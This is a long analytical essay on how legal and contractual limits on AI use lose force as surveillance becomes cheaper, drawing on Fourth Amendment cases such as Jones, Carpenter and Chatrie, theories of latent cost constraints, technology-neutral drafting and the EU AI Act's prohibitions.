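# Writing limits on AI use that keep their force as AI becomes more capable

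## How a limit on AI use loses coverage while its words stay the same

A use restriction is a term in a statute, contract or company policy that limits what people may do with an AI system. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act contains several, including a ban on AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. Government agencies agree to others when they buy AI services, and the companies selling those services include more in the terms every customer accepts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, has prohibitions that apply to all users, further requirements for uses that pose an elevated risk of harm to individuals, and guidelines for particular products such as consumer chatbots.

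People draft a limit on AI use with some idea of what others can do and what it costs them. When capabilities and prices change, the limit may prevent less of the conduct it was meant to prevent. A limit's coverage is the share of unwanted conduct that it prevents. Loss of coverage is a fall in that share caused by new capability or lower cost while the text stays the same.

The current statement of the problem comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to remove two use restrictions from its contract with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that any mass domestic surveillance by AI that is legal today is legal only because the law "has not yet caught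 up" with what AI can do. His example was purchased data. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sellers without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI can assemble them into a full picture of any person's life, and do so for a whole population.

### The parts of a use restriction

This invented contract clause shows the parts of a restriction: "During the term of this agreement the Agency shall not intentionally use the Model to track persons in the United States, except in an investigation that a court has authorised. The Provider's reading of this clause governs until a court rules otherwise."

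| Part | Words in the clause | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | "the Agency" | Whether a contractor who runs the model for the Agency may do the tracking |
| The act | "use the Model to track" | Whether working out last year's movements from old records counts as tracking |
| The object | "persons in the United States" | Americans abroad, and datasets that name nobody |
| State of mind | "intentionally" | Tracking that the Agency foresees but does not aim at |
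| Exceptions | "an investigation that a court has authorised" | How many people one investigation may take in |
| Duration | "during the term of this agreement" | What the Agency may do afterwards with the profiles it has made |
| Who interprets it | "the Provider's reading" | Who decides urgent cases, before the Provider has given a reading |

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) similarly divides a regulation's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and when, then concentrates on the "what", as drafters also tend to do. The last row of the table can matter just as much. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei described Pentagon language that seemed to accept Anthropic's terms but included qualifiers like "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Such a qualifier leaves the description of the forbidden act unchanged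 but lets the restricted party decide whether to allow it.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers sort legal commands into rules and standards. The author of a rule, such as "Drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour", settles its content in advance. With a standard, such as "Drive at a reasonable speed", a judge supplies most of the content after the drive. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and apply because each driver and judge has to work out what they require. When people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or elaborate.

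A rule's content is fixed when it is written, so it may not cover an AI technique that its author never imagined. A standard can cover the new technique, but its content depends on what judges or contracting officers consider reasonable or practicable at the time, and their view can become stricter or looser.

### One rule at two prices

Suppose a statute forbids an agency from demanding a person's records from a company without a warrant, but doesn't cover records the agency buys. The legislators wanted the agency to leave people alone unless it suspected them of something. The country has 200 million adults, and the agency has 16,000 open cases and $10 million a year to review records.

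An analyst needs ten hours to review each person, at $60 an hour, so each review costs $600 and the budget covers about 16,700 people. The open cases use $9.6 million of the budget. The agency could spend the rest on reviewing about 670 people it does not suspect, but a sensible manager would probably put the money to better use.

Then a language model brings the cost of a review down to $0.50. The same budget now pays for reviews of 20 million people, one adult in ten. Reviewing the open cases costs $8,000, so almost the whole budget can go to reviewing people under no suspicion. The statute's wording has not changed, and the agency's lawyers can approve the new programme in good faith. The cheaper review may well be worse, but that doesn't protect the people reviewed, since an error rate of one in a hundred would mean wrongly flagging 200,000 of them.

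The statute never covered purchased records, so as written it lost no coverage when the price fell. But only the price had protected people, which is why coverage should be counted over conduct that somebody can afford to carry out. At $600 a person, the gap in the statute exposed about 670 people, and at fifty cents it exposes nearly 20 million.

Few price falls have this effect. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, which classifies the legal problems that new technology causes, Bennett Moses (2007) observes that a marginally faster or cheaper way to make a widget rarely calls for a direct legal response. The price in the example falls 1,200-fold, which creates a programme that nobody would have proposed at the old price.

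The figures are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), earlier surveillance software mostly linked datasets by a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number, and analysts had to categorize the material before the software could use it. Language models can work directly on reports, transcripts and posts, and can infer a person's politics from text that does not mention politics. Fewer people can therefore process more data.

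### Four routes to loss of coverage

Some acts escape a restriction because they were once too impractical for anyone to forbid. The usual example is bulk analysis of purchased data, which Amodei told CBS News "isn't illegal" and was "just never useful before the era of AI". David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, similarly said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans used to be "computationally impractical". Both statements somewhat exaggerate the change, since intelligence agencies were combining location, browsing and financial data on platforms such as Palantir's Gotham well before language models arrived, as Just Security recounts. Agencies can now examine more people, and examine them more closely, for the same money.

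A new method can also fall outside a definition. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, but wrote it around digital tapes. As Bennett Moses recounts, the Act brought them nothing for the vast amount of copying that moved to the internet. Even the tense of a verb can limit what a law covers. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected people with an impairment that "limits" a major life activity, and the Supreme Court read the present tense as excluding future disabilities. When genetic tests let employers learn of a disease before any symptoms appeared, a worker rejected for that reason had at best an uncertain claim.

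A standard can keep its wording while the benchmark it refers to changes. A ban on monitoring "beyond what people reasonably expect" weakens as people grow used to monitoring. Such a change is not always a loss. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), by the law professor Michael Dorf, says autonomous weapons probably violate international law at present because they would do so little to spare civilians. If they one day harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do, the same standard might permit or even favour them. The standard would then have lost coverage if its drafters also wanted a human being to make the decision to kill, but not if they cared only about civilian deaths. The text alone may not settle which they wanted.

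An exception to a limit can become the main way that agencies obtain data. The US Supreme Court requires the government to get a warrant before compelling a phone company to hand over a customer's location history. Agencies maintain that this requirement does not apply to purchases, and Just Security reports that they now buy such data in bulk from commercial brokers. A second Just Security article describes how the same thing could happen with "incidental" collection, the capture of Americans' messages when the National Security Agency (NSA) monitors the foreigners with whom they correspond. The NSA had almost 350,000 foreign targets in 2025. If AI helps it select and monitor many more, it will also collect more of Americans' messages without making any American a target.

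One programme may escape a limit in more than one of these ways. An agency that buys location data avoids the warrant requirement, and when it then analyses the data with an AI model, it does something no one thought to forbid. A limit on such a programme has to cover both the purchase and the analysis.

### Overreach

The opposite failure is overreach, in which new technology brings harmless conduct under an old text. Bennett Moses illustrates both failures with a sign that forbids vehicles in a park, put up to keep the park quiet and clean. The sign would exclude a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces gently off whatever it hits, but might fail to exclude a noisy, dirty "hover car" that flies above the park. The person who wrote the sign may have accepted a rough fit between its words and its purpose for the sake of clarity, but did so with the vehicles of the day in mind.

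A rule can overreach because its exception is too narrow. American courts long excluded written records as hearsay unless they met certain conditions, including that the entry be the original or first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so ordinary business accounts began to fail this condition, and many courts changed the rule to admit them.

AI companies also have to avoid writing limits that are too broad or too narrow. In an update to its policy, Anthropic said that it restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring by law enforcement while it supports "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases". Without some such exception, a ban on profiling might stop a police department from using AI to help with filing. But bulk analysis of records is also analytical in the ordinary sense. An exception that prevents overreach is a likely place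 for a limit to lose coverage later, and what this one allows depends mostly on how people interpret "appropriate".

### Breach, weak enforcement and amendment

Loss of coverage closely resembles what the political scientists Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, call "drift", in which people deliberately hold a policy in place while its context shifts and changes its effects. Their example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Loss of coverage can begin without anyone intending it, but once it has begun, those who gain from it need only prevent an update to keep it going, as with drift.

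Losing coverage is different from ordinary breach. If the agency in the budget example demanded records from a phone company without a warrant, it would break the statute, whatever the price per review. If nobody had the staff to notice, the problem would be weak enforcement. Technology can also weaken enforcement. Bennett Moses mentions radar detectors, which help speeding drivers avoid the police but do not change what the speed limit covers. More inspectors would help against those drivers, but they would not stop the agency's $10 million programme, because it is lawful.

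The line is less clear when someone stretches a word's meaning. In *When do institutions "bite"?*, a study of how institutions change, Capoccia counts reinterpreting a rule, like outright defection, as a form of non-compliance. An agency that decides "tracking" means only live tracking may be applying the clause or evading it, depending largely on who has authority to interpret it.

Amendment differs from loss of coverage because it changes a limit's words, and it may leave the scope unchanged. In its *Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised to update the text as the technology and its risks evolved, and it has since replaced that version. When Anthropic later rewrote its terms on law enforcement, it stated that the update did not change what it allowed or prohibited.

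### The dispute over whether the law has fallen behind

Several people who know the field reject Amodei's premise. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further restriction was necessary because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that the department has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. But policy is a weaker safeguard than statute, since the executive can rewrite it alone. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The replacement requires respect for civil liberties but gives no detail on how agencies should ensure it.

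In *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* (2026), Dorf partly agrees with the Pentagon, since mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches. Yet he thinks Anthropic was right to want explicit terms, because it could not trust the department to interpret the law correctly.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects more broadly that the general tools of the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, are already the best means of governing new technology. It also argues that special statutes are brittle and protect incumbents. This seems more persuasive for disputes between private parties than for an agency that buys data, where most of the relevant law is constitutional or statutory.

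On the other side, two civil liberties organisations argued in a brief in Anthropic's case against the government that existing law is inadequate to the dangers of AI surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Some of the disagreement is about words, because "mass surveillance" has no specific technical meaning in American surveillance law, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon's assurance looks weakest on purchased data. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill, with votes from both parties, to stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and the purchases continue.

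## Cost as an unwritten limit, and how courts respond when it falls

In the budget example, the price of $600 a review protected people, though no legislator had voted for it. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such a cost a "latent structural constraint". A latent constraint is a by-product of the technology of the day, unlike an explicit constraint such as a fence, which somebody builds to keep others out. When Surden wrote, sequencing a stranger's DNA to look for signs of future disease was so expensive that legislators did not need to regulate it.

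The argument that Surden and later writers build on such costs has four steps:

1. Some unwanted conduct goes unregulated because it is too expensive to be common.
2. People rely on the expense as they would rely on a law.
3. New technology removes the expense, and the protection disappears although no legislator has repealed anything.
4. Lawmakers therefore have to act if people are to keep the protection they had.

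Surden asks legislators to decide whether a protection lost when costs fell should be replaced by law, instead of letting it disappear just because a tool became cheaper. He does not claim that every such protection should be replaced. Anyone who wants to restore one must also argue that people were entitled to it, or were at least better off with it.

His main example is paper court records. A single case can produce thousands of pages, which the public may read, and some contain Social Security numbers and bank details. Before courts put their files online, anyone looking for those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for boxes of paper and read until they found them. A few people might do that for a particular reason, but nobody could search everyone's records this way.

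The US Supreme Court had accepted similar reasoning in *Justice Department v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FBI's "rap sheet" on a man named Charles Medico, which would list any arrests, charges and convictions. Much of what a rap sheet contains is already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Justices let the FBI withhold Medico's. They saw a vast difference between records that someone might find after a diligent search and a computerised summary in one place, and they gave weight to the "practical obscurity" of the scattered originals. The Act exempts law enforcement records whose release could amount to an "unwarranted" invasion of privacy, and the word "unwarranted" was open enough to let the judges consider that a summary removes the effort of searching. The ruling restricted only the public's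 access, so the FBI could go on compiling and using such files.

A law that replaces a cost usually protects people less well. Surden compares a speed limit, which deters drivers who expect a fine, with a car whose computer will not let it exceed 100 miles an hour. A very high cost works like the computer, because nobody has to detect or prove a breach. Once a legislature or an AI company replaces the cost with a use restriction, somebody has to find violations and act on them.

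Surden also thinks legislators can anticipate such losses. They can ask which cost a new tool lowers and what unwanted conduct that cost now prevents, and then legislate before the tool spreads. A language model mostly lowers the cost of reading, so legislators would look first at files that are safe only because nobody has time to read them.

### What it costs to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated one such constraint, the cost of following a suspect around the clock without the suspect noticing. They valued an FBI agent's time at about $50 an hour, based on pay and benefits. On foot or by car, the job takes five agents, placed so that one can follow whichever way the target turns. With a beeper, a radio transmitter hidden on the target's car, it takes two agents driving a few miles behind. Two agents can fit a GPS tracker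 in an hour and remove it in another, and the tracking service costs $40 a month. For phone location data, the essay uses the fees that phone companies charged the police in 2009.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
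| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone data from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone data from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone data from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Following a suspect covertly with five cars for 28 days cost 2.6 times as much as using a beeper and 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker. When the Supreme Court ruled on GPS tracking in 2012, the FBI had 3,000 trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following 3,000 people covertly by car would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the bureau employed.

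Bankston and Soltani propose a test based on these figures. Under American law, police conduct counts as a "search", which normally requires a warrant, if it intrudes on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Under their test, a new technique does so if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. The test fits the case law, since the Court allowed beeper tracking on public roads in the 1980s and later objected to GPS tracking. But for 28 days of tracking, any multiple between about three and nearly 300 would separate the two equally well. They concede that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary and offer cost as one factor among several.

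The result also depends on which earlier technique a court uses for comparison. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation, and count GPS and phone tracking as one generation. The 1,200-fold fall in the budget example would easily meet their test. If the same fall had come in four steps of about sixfold each, and a court had compared each tool only with the one before it, no step would have met the test. The price of AI analysis could plausibly fall in small steps like these.

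A more serious gap for AI is that the estimates cover only the cost of collecting location data, not the cost of reviewing it. Review accounted for the whole $600 in the budget example, and the essay leaves data mining to later work. Bankston and Soltani discuss a measure, suggested by the law professor Paul Ohm, that would capture cheaper review. Ohm proposed that solving a crime should take as long on average today as it did in the past, and that the police should have to produce the statistics. That would count any real improvement in detective work as a problem. The Supreme Court had already declined, in one of the beeper cases, to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that they object only to radical increases in police power that come without new legal limits.

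### Equilibrium-adjustment

Judges had been responding to new police tools long before anyone proposed a numerical test. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that they have followed a pattern. He imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have tools. The police may watch and question people in public, but they need probable cause for an arrest and ordinarily a warrant to search a home. These rules give the police a certain amount of power, which every new tool changes. A flashlight increases it by letting an officer see into dark places, and a telephone reduces it by letting conspirators plan a crime without an officer seeing them meet.

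According to Kerr, judges try to restore the earlier balance by tightening the Fourth Amendment's rules when a tool greatly increases police power and loosening them when it greatly helps criminals. Cars helped criminals, and the police may now search a car without a warrant where they would need one for a house. Kerr thinks the Court got wiretapping wrong at first, when it ruled in *Olmstead* (1928) that it was not a search. The Court reversed itself in *Katz* (1967), after the telephone had become central to people's lives.

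Kerr says that judges try to keep the balance, and he takes no position on whether they succeed. He defends the practice on the grounds that judges know little about policing and cannot predict what a new rule will do, but do have experience of the old rule under the old facts. From that experience they can tell which way to adjust the rule, but it gives them little help with how far. A judge who followed Kerr would also give the police more power if suspects used AI to hide from them on a large scale, so people who want a permanent limit on surveillance cannot rely on his theory.

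Kerr has since become more confident about the theory's standing. In Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, he calls equilibrium-adjustment "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology". He relies on *Riley* (2014), which requires police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, and *Carpenter* (2018), on phone location records.

### Jones and Carpenter

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine Justices agreed that this was a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device.

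Justice Alito, writing for four Justices, relied on cost. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have needed a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could justify. In his view, short-term monitoring on public streets was acceptable, but long-term GPS monitoring was a search in most investigations. He thought the tracking in this case had become a search before the four weeks were over, but declined to say exactly when. Justice Sotomayor agreed about long-term monitoring, so five Justices supported reasoning close to Surden's. As Bankston and Soltani point out, however, Alito's opinion gave lower courts no cost figures to use in their calculations.

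*Carpenter v. United States* concerned phone company records of which cell sites a customer's phone connects to. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. The Court refused to extend the doctrine to these location records because they reveal far more than dialled numbers do, and people can hardly avoid creating them, since phones are indispensable to modern life. The records also let the police look back in time at anyone, including people who were not suspects when the company recorded their location. Chief Justice Roberts mentioned that this was cheap compared with traditional methods. But the Court decided only that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and left shorter periods open.

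Lower courts then had to apply the decision to other kinds of data. *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022), by the law professor Matthew Tokson, examines state and federal rulings that cited the case up to March 2021. The factors that mattered most were how revealing the data was, how much of it the police obtained and whether people disclosed it automatically. None of these is a measure of cost, though cheap collection makes it easier to obtain a lot of data.

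### Chatrie

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to hand over data about phones near a given place at a given time. This one covered a circle of 150-metre radius, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google was to supply anonymous location data for every phone in the circle, then two hours of data for a shorter list that officers selected, and finally names. According to *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026), Google began with 19 users and ended with three names, including that of Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

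On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court found that the reasons given in *Carpenter* applied at least as well to Google's data. The cell-site records in *Carpenter* located a phone an average of 101 times a day, to within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Google's Location History located a phone about 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres, and could show which floor of a building it was on.

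The government argued that a couple of hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court refused to create an exception for short periods, because even brief monitoring can expose a person's political, religious or sexual associations. Kagan wrote that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies whatever the quantity of information. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. The Court answered that Google prompted users repeatedly, warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location.

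This goes further than the cost argument alone. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, following one man with five cars for two hours costs $550, which many police forces could afford. But no force could have paid its officers to follow an unknown man before he committed the robbery. Location History let the police reconstruct people's past movements with no real effort, an ability that the Court stressed and that no amount of money could have bought before.

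Alito, who had written the cost reasoning in *Jones*, dissented. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), he considered the period short and the credit union a public place, and thought Chatrie had shared the data by opting in. His position is consistent with *Jones*, where he accepted short-term monitoring. So a judge can believe that cost used to protect privacy and still find no search when the police take a small amount of data cheaply.

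Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but rejected the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), he would ask whether Chatrie's Location History counted as his "papers or effects", the amendment's words. Protection on this basis would not weaken as people grew used to surveillance, but it would probably be weaker for someone whose face appears in a city's camera footage, since that person does not own the recording.

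The Court sent the question of whether the warrant itself was valid back to the Court of Appeals. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that the later stages were unlawful. UNC School of Government notes that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant, or how the decision affects warrants for data on everyone who typed a particular search term. The Court's holding refers to police who "demand" data, so it does not settle what happens when an agency buys it. Where the ruling applies, the protection may be weak. Jason Hong, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Macdonald that a warrant is "a pretty low bar" because judges approve the overwhelming majority of applications.

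### Whether anyone chose the old cost

The weakest part of Surden's argument is the claim that people relied on the old cost, because most never thought about it. Kerr has pointed out, in a passage that Bankston and Soltani quote, that some people guess invasions of privacy are common, others guess they are rare, and hardly anyone knows. It is more plausible that legislators relied on the cost, since they had no need to forbid something that hardly anybody could afford to do.

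Even so, it is difficult to show that legislators had the cost in mind. Surden accepts that dependence on a latent constraint is more often accidental than deliberate, so he does not treat the absence of a privacy law as proof that anyone chose to leave people unprotected. By the same reasoning, it does not prove that anyone chose to protect them. With court records, the deliberate choice was to let the public read the files, and the difficulty of reading them was accidental. A law that recreated the difficulty in full would undermine that choice.

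It would also stop useful work, because the cost of searching paper files held back journalists and researchers as well as identity thieves. Surden therefore recommends a principle of "least constraint", under which lawmakers forbid the conduct they know to be harmful and permit the rest. For court records, that might mean banning the collection of Social Security numbers while leaving the files searchable. The principle limits overreach, but it covers only harms that someone has already identified, and an AI system may later make others practical.

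People negotiating a contract are better placed than a judge interpreting an old statute, because they can record that they have left a use unrestricted because it is currently too expensive to matter. Nobody would then have to guess whether the contract's silence meant permission.

### Which earlier balance to restore

Slobogin (2011) argued that equilibrium-adjustment is originalism in disguise, because it looks back to the eighteenth century for the proper balance. He also thought it a poor guide to the cases, including the Court's suggestion that police may use devices in "general public use" to see into a home. In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), Kerr replied that a judge can start from any date before the new technology arrived. His example was *Jones*, in which Scalia wanted to preserve the privacy people had in 1791, Alito the privacy they had before computers, and Sotomayor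 the privacy they had before the digital age.

That answers the charge of originalism but leaves the starting date open. Slobogin objected that analysts could use the theory to reach opposite results, and Kerr agreed. Kerr thinks it is enough for a theory to frame the debate, because so many judges decide these cases over so many decades. That may be reasonable for a description of constitutional law, but it is less useful to an agency that wants to know today whether it may run a programme, or to the people it would keep files on.

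The date a court chooses as its baseline could decide a case about AI. A model that reviews 20 million people would be an enormous change from the time when only human analysts read files, but a slight change from last year's model if that one could review 15 million. Baselines can also move without a ruling, as people grow used to monitoring. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that the law contributes to this by ignoring small, everyday intrusions, such as those from doorbell cameras and smart glasses.

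The lawyer Scott Greenfield, whom Blackman (2011) quotes in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr’s new article*, objected that Kerr weighs the interests of the police against those of criminals when he should weigh them against those of citizens. Innocent people are searched too, and courts seldom hear about it. Greenfield added that the balance reflects the outlook of a handful of Justices, not any agreement in society. His first objection applies to the agency in the budget example, because almost everyone it reviews at fifty cents is innocent, and few would ever learn of the review or have a reason to go to court.

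### The wait for a ruling

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The robbery in Chatrie's case took place in 2019, a district court ruled in 2022, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2026. By then Google had moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, so a warrant to Google would no longer produce the data. The decision still matters for other apps that collect people's locations. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing from it, because courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant.

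Kerr thinks it is good for courts to wait before ruling on a new technology. Judges who rule early may misjudge how people will use it, as he thinks they did in *Olmstead*, a mistake that took 39 years to correct. Waiting also gives Congress a chance to write more flexible rules. Justice Scalia rejected this approach in a 2010 case about text messages, writing that changing times are "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

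The case for waiting looks weaker for AI. Kerr wants courts to wait until the technology and its uses are stable, and there is little sign of that happening. While judges wait, agencies build programmes and budgets around the new capability. It gradually becomes the status quo, which a later court may take as its baseline. Congress may not legislate in the meantime, as the Senate's inaction on purchased data illustrates.

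### Limits on private parties

The Fourth Amendment binds governments, so no court would tighten it to stop a company from using a model to profile 20 million people for its own purposes, though the company might break other laws. Many of Surden's examples involve private snooping, such as a stranger who uses a radio reader to identify what is inside a closed briefcase. In those cases, it is up to legislators to restore the lost protection. Judges also have no general power to make an AI supplier's contract stricter because the customer's costs have fallen. If the parties want their restriction to tighten as analysis gets cheaper, they have to write that into the contract.

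One way is to limit quantity directly. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) propose numerical limits on how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. A contract could set a similar limit. At $600 a review, the agency's budget covered about 16,700 people a year, and a clause with that number as its maximum would have kept the agency to the same total at fifty cents a review. The drafters would have to justify the number and define what counts as reviewing one person, since a single model query can search the records of an entire population.

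## Technology-neutral wording

An annual limit of 16,700 reviews would restrict the agency equally whether it used analysts, a language model or a tool nobody has invented yet. Such wording, which lawyers call technology-neutral, describes a function, an act or an effect without specifying the technical means. European Union lawmakers have relied on the principle since the 1990s, and many people expect neutral laws to outlast the technology of their day. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) questioned whether neutrality is as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie" and pointed out that its supporters do not all mean the same thing by it.

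### What "neutral" can mean

A law can be called technology-neutral if it favours no technology over its rivals. The EU's 2002 telecommunications framework was neutral in this sense, since regulators were not supposed to discriminate between competing networks. The term can also mean that a law regulates effects and leaves the means open. An emissions trading scheme, for example, limits companies' carbon emissions but lets each company decide how to cut its own. In a third sense, a neutral law is one that keeps working as technology changes. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) considers the principle most useful to people drafting legislation. Koops thinks drafters should avoid naming specific technologies to the extent that this helps a law last and still leaves it certain enough to follow.

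*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) criticises the principle as it appears in American copyright law. According to Linford's reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016), Greenberg identifies the principle's two purposes there as making the statute last and treating old and new technologies alike.

A restriction can be neutral in one sense and not in another. A contract that bans an agency from using any company's language model to profile citizens treats all the companies equally, but it stops working once the agency switches to another kind of software. A restriction that regulates effects may not last either, because the drafter may name the wrong effect, just as a limit on carbon dioxide does nothing about methane. A restriction is sure to keep its coverage only if it is neutral in the sense that it still applies after the technology changes.

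### The case for general words

Neutral wording continues to apply to new tools if three things are true. What people want to do to one another must change more slowly than the tools they use. A word for the act, such as "track", must fit new ways of doing it. And the judges or officials who apply the word must agree that it fits.

Fraud meets all three conditions well. People have committed it by letter, by telephone and with cloned voices, and a court needs no new definition for each. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson uses cases like this to defend the common law. He argues that if general words last, the most general law should last longest, including compensation for harm, freedom to contract, due process and ordinary criminal law. He thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

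Dickinson argues partly from history that people tend to marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, the US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid regulation. Dickinson also argues that legislators cannot gather the information needed to write good rules for a fast-moving technology. One of his examples of a statute that protects incumbents is a Mississippi law that required social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small platform Bluesky then stopped operating in the state.

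Yet Dickinson's own history includes a general law that failed because of volume. The English Crown used to punish seditious writing after publication. Once printers could produce copies quickly, a pamphlet had usually spread before officials caught anyone, so the Crown began to license printers and censor books in advance. The older law named no technology and the pamphlets remained illegal, but enforcement had depended on there being few copies.

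Dickinson's argument is compatible with putting use restrictions in a contract. Freedom to contract is one of the general tools he wants to preserve, and an AI company that refuses to sell its model for surveillance is using that freedom.

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, shares Dickinson's doubts about prediction but recommends nearly the opposite. He argues that legislators cannot write a text that will still fit AI systems years later, because these systems develop abilities that nobody could have deduced from earlier ones. He assessed eight EU digital laws, adopted between 2022 and 2024, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. Most of the laws provide for collecting information about their own effects, but he found little that obliges anyone to act on it. He recommends keeping fundamental principles in primary law and letting regulators change technical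 thresholds quickly.

The EU's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which describes AI agents fairly well, since they carry out long tasks with little supervision. Schrepel therefore goes too far when he says that no amount of elasticity in the original text could have anticipated them. It was much harder to foresee which duties the makers of agents should have. And faster revision helps only if the agency being restricted does not control the revisions.

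### The definition and two prohibitions in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the Artificial Intelligence Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The definition does not mention neural networks or any other technique. During drafting, parts of the AI industry and the governments of the member states pressed for a narrower definition based on machine learning, because companies could then tell more easily whether the Act applied to them. The broader definition that legislators adopted also covers systems that reason from encoded knowledge or logical rules, and it would probably cover whatever replaces today's language models.

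The definition is neutral between kinds of AI, but it does not cover simpler software. For example, an analyst could write an ordinary database query that lists every phone detected at a particular mosque on four Fridays in a row. The query follows a fixed instruction and infers nothing, so it is probably not an AI system, though it may reveal as much about the people on the list as a language model would.

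Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits building facial-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". The harm is that a stranger can identify anyone from a photograph, but the text describes only one way of getting the photographs. A company could buy 50 million portraits from commercial sellers without scraping anything. Another could search the live web for each face without keeping a database. Both could offer much the same service, and both would have a fair argument that the prohibition does not apply to them.

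The AI Act's newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

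This wording should last better than the ban on scraping, because it describes what the system produces rather than how the system obtains its material. It would cover a new kind of image generator as soon as somebody released it. Other words in it still leave gaps. A person who makes the same picture by hand in ordinary editing software has not used an AI system, and a recognisable but cartoonish picture may not be "realistic".

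Legislators had to add this prohibition because the 2024 version of Article 5 did not contain it. Apps that undress people in photographs already existed then, so the omission was not the result of an unforeseeable invention. Article 5 lists particular practices, and it does not cover an unlisted practice, however neutral the wording of each entry.

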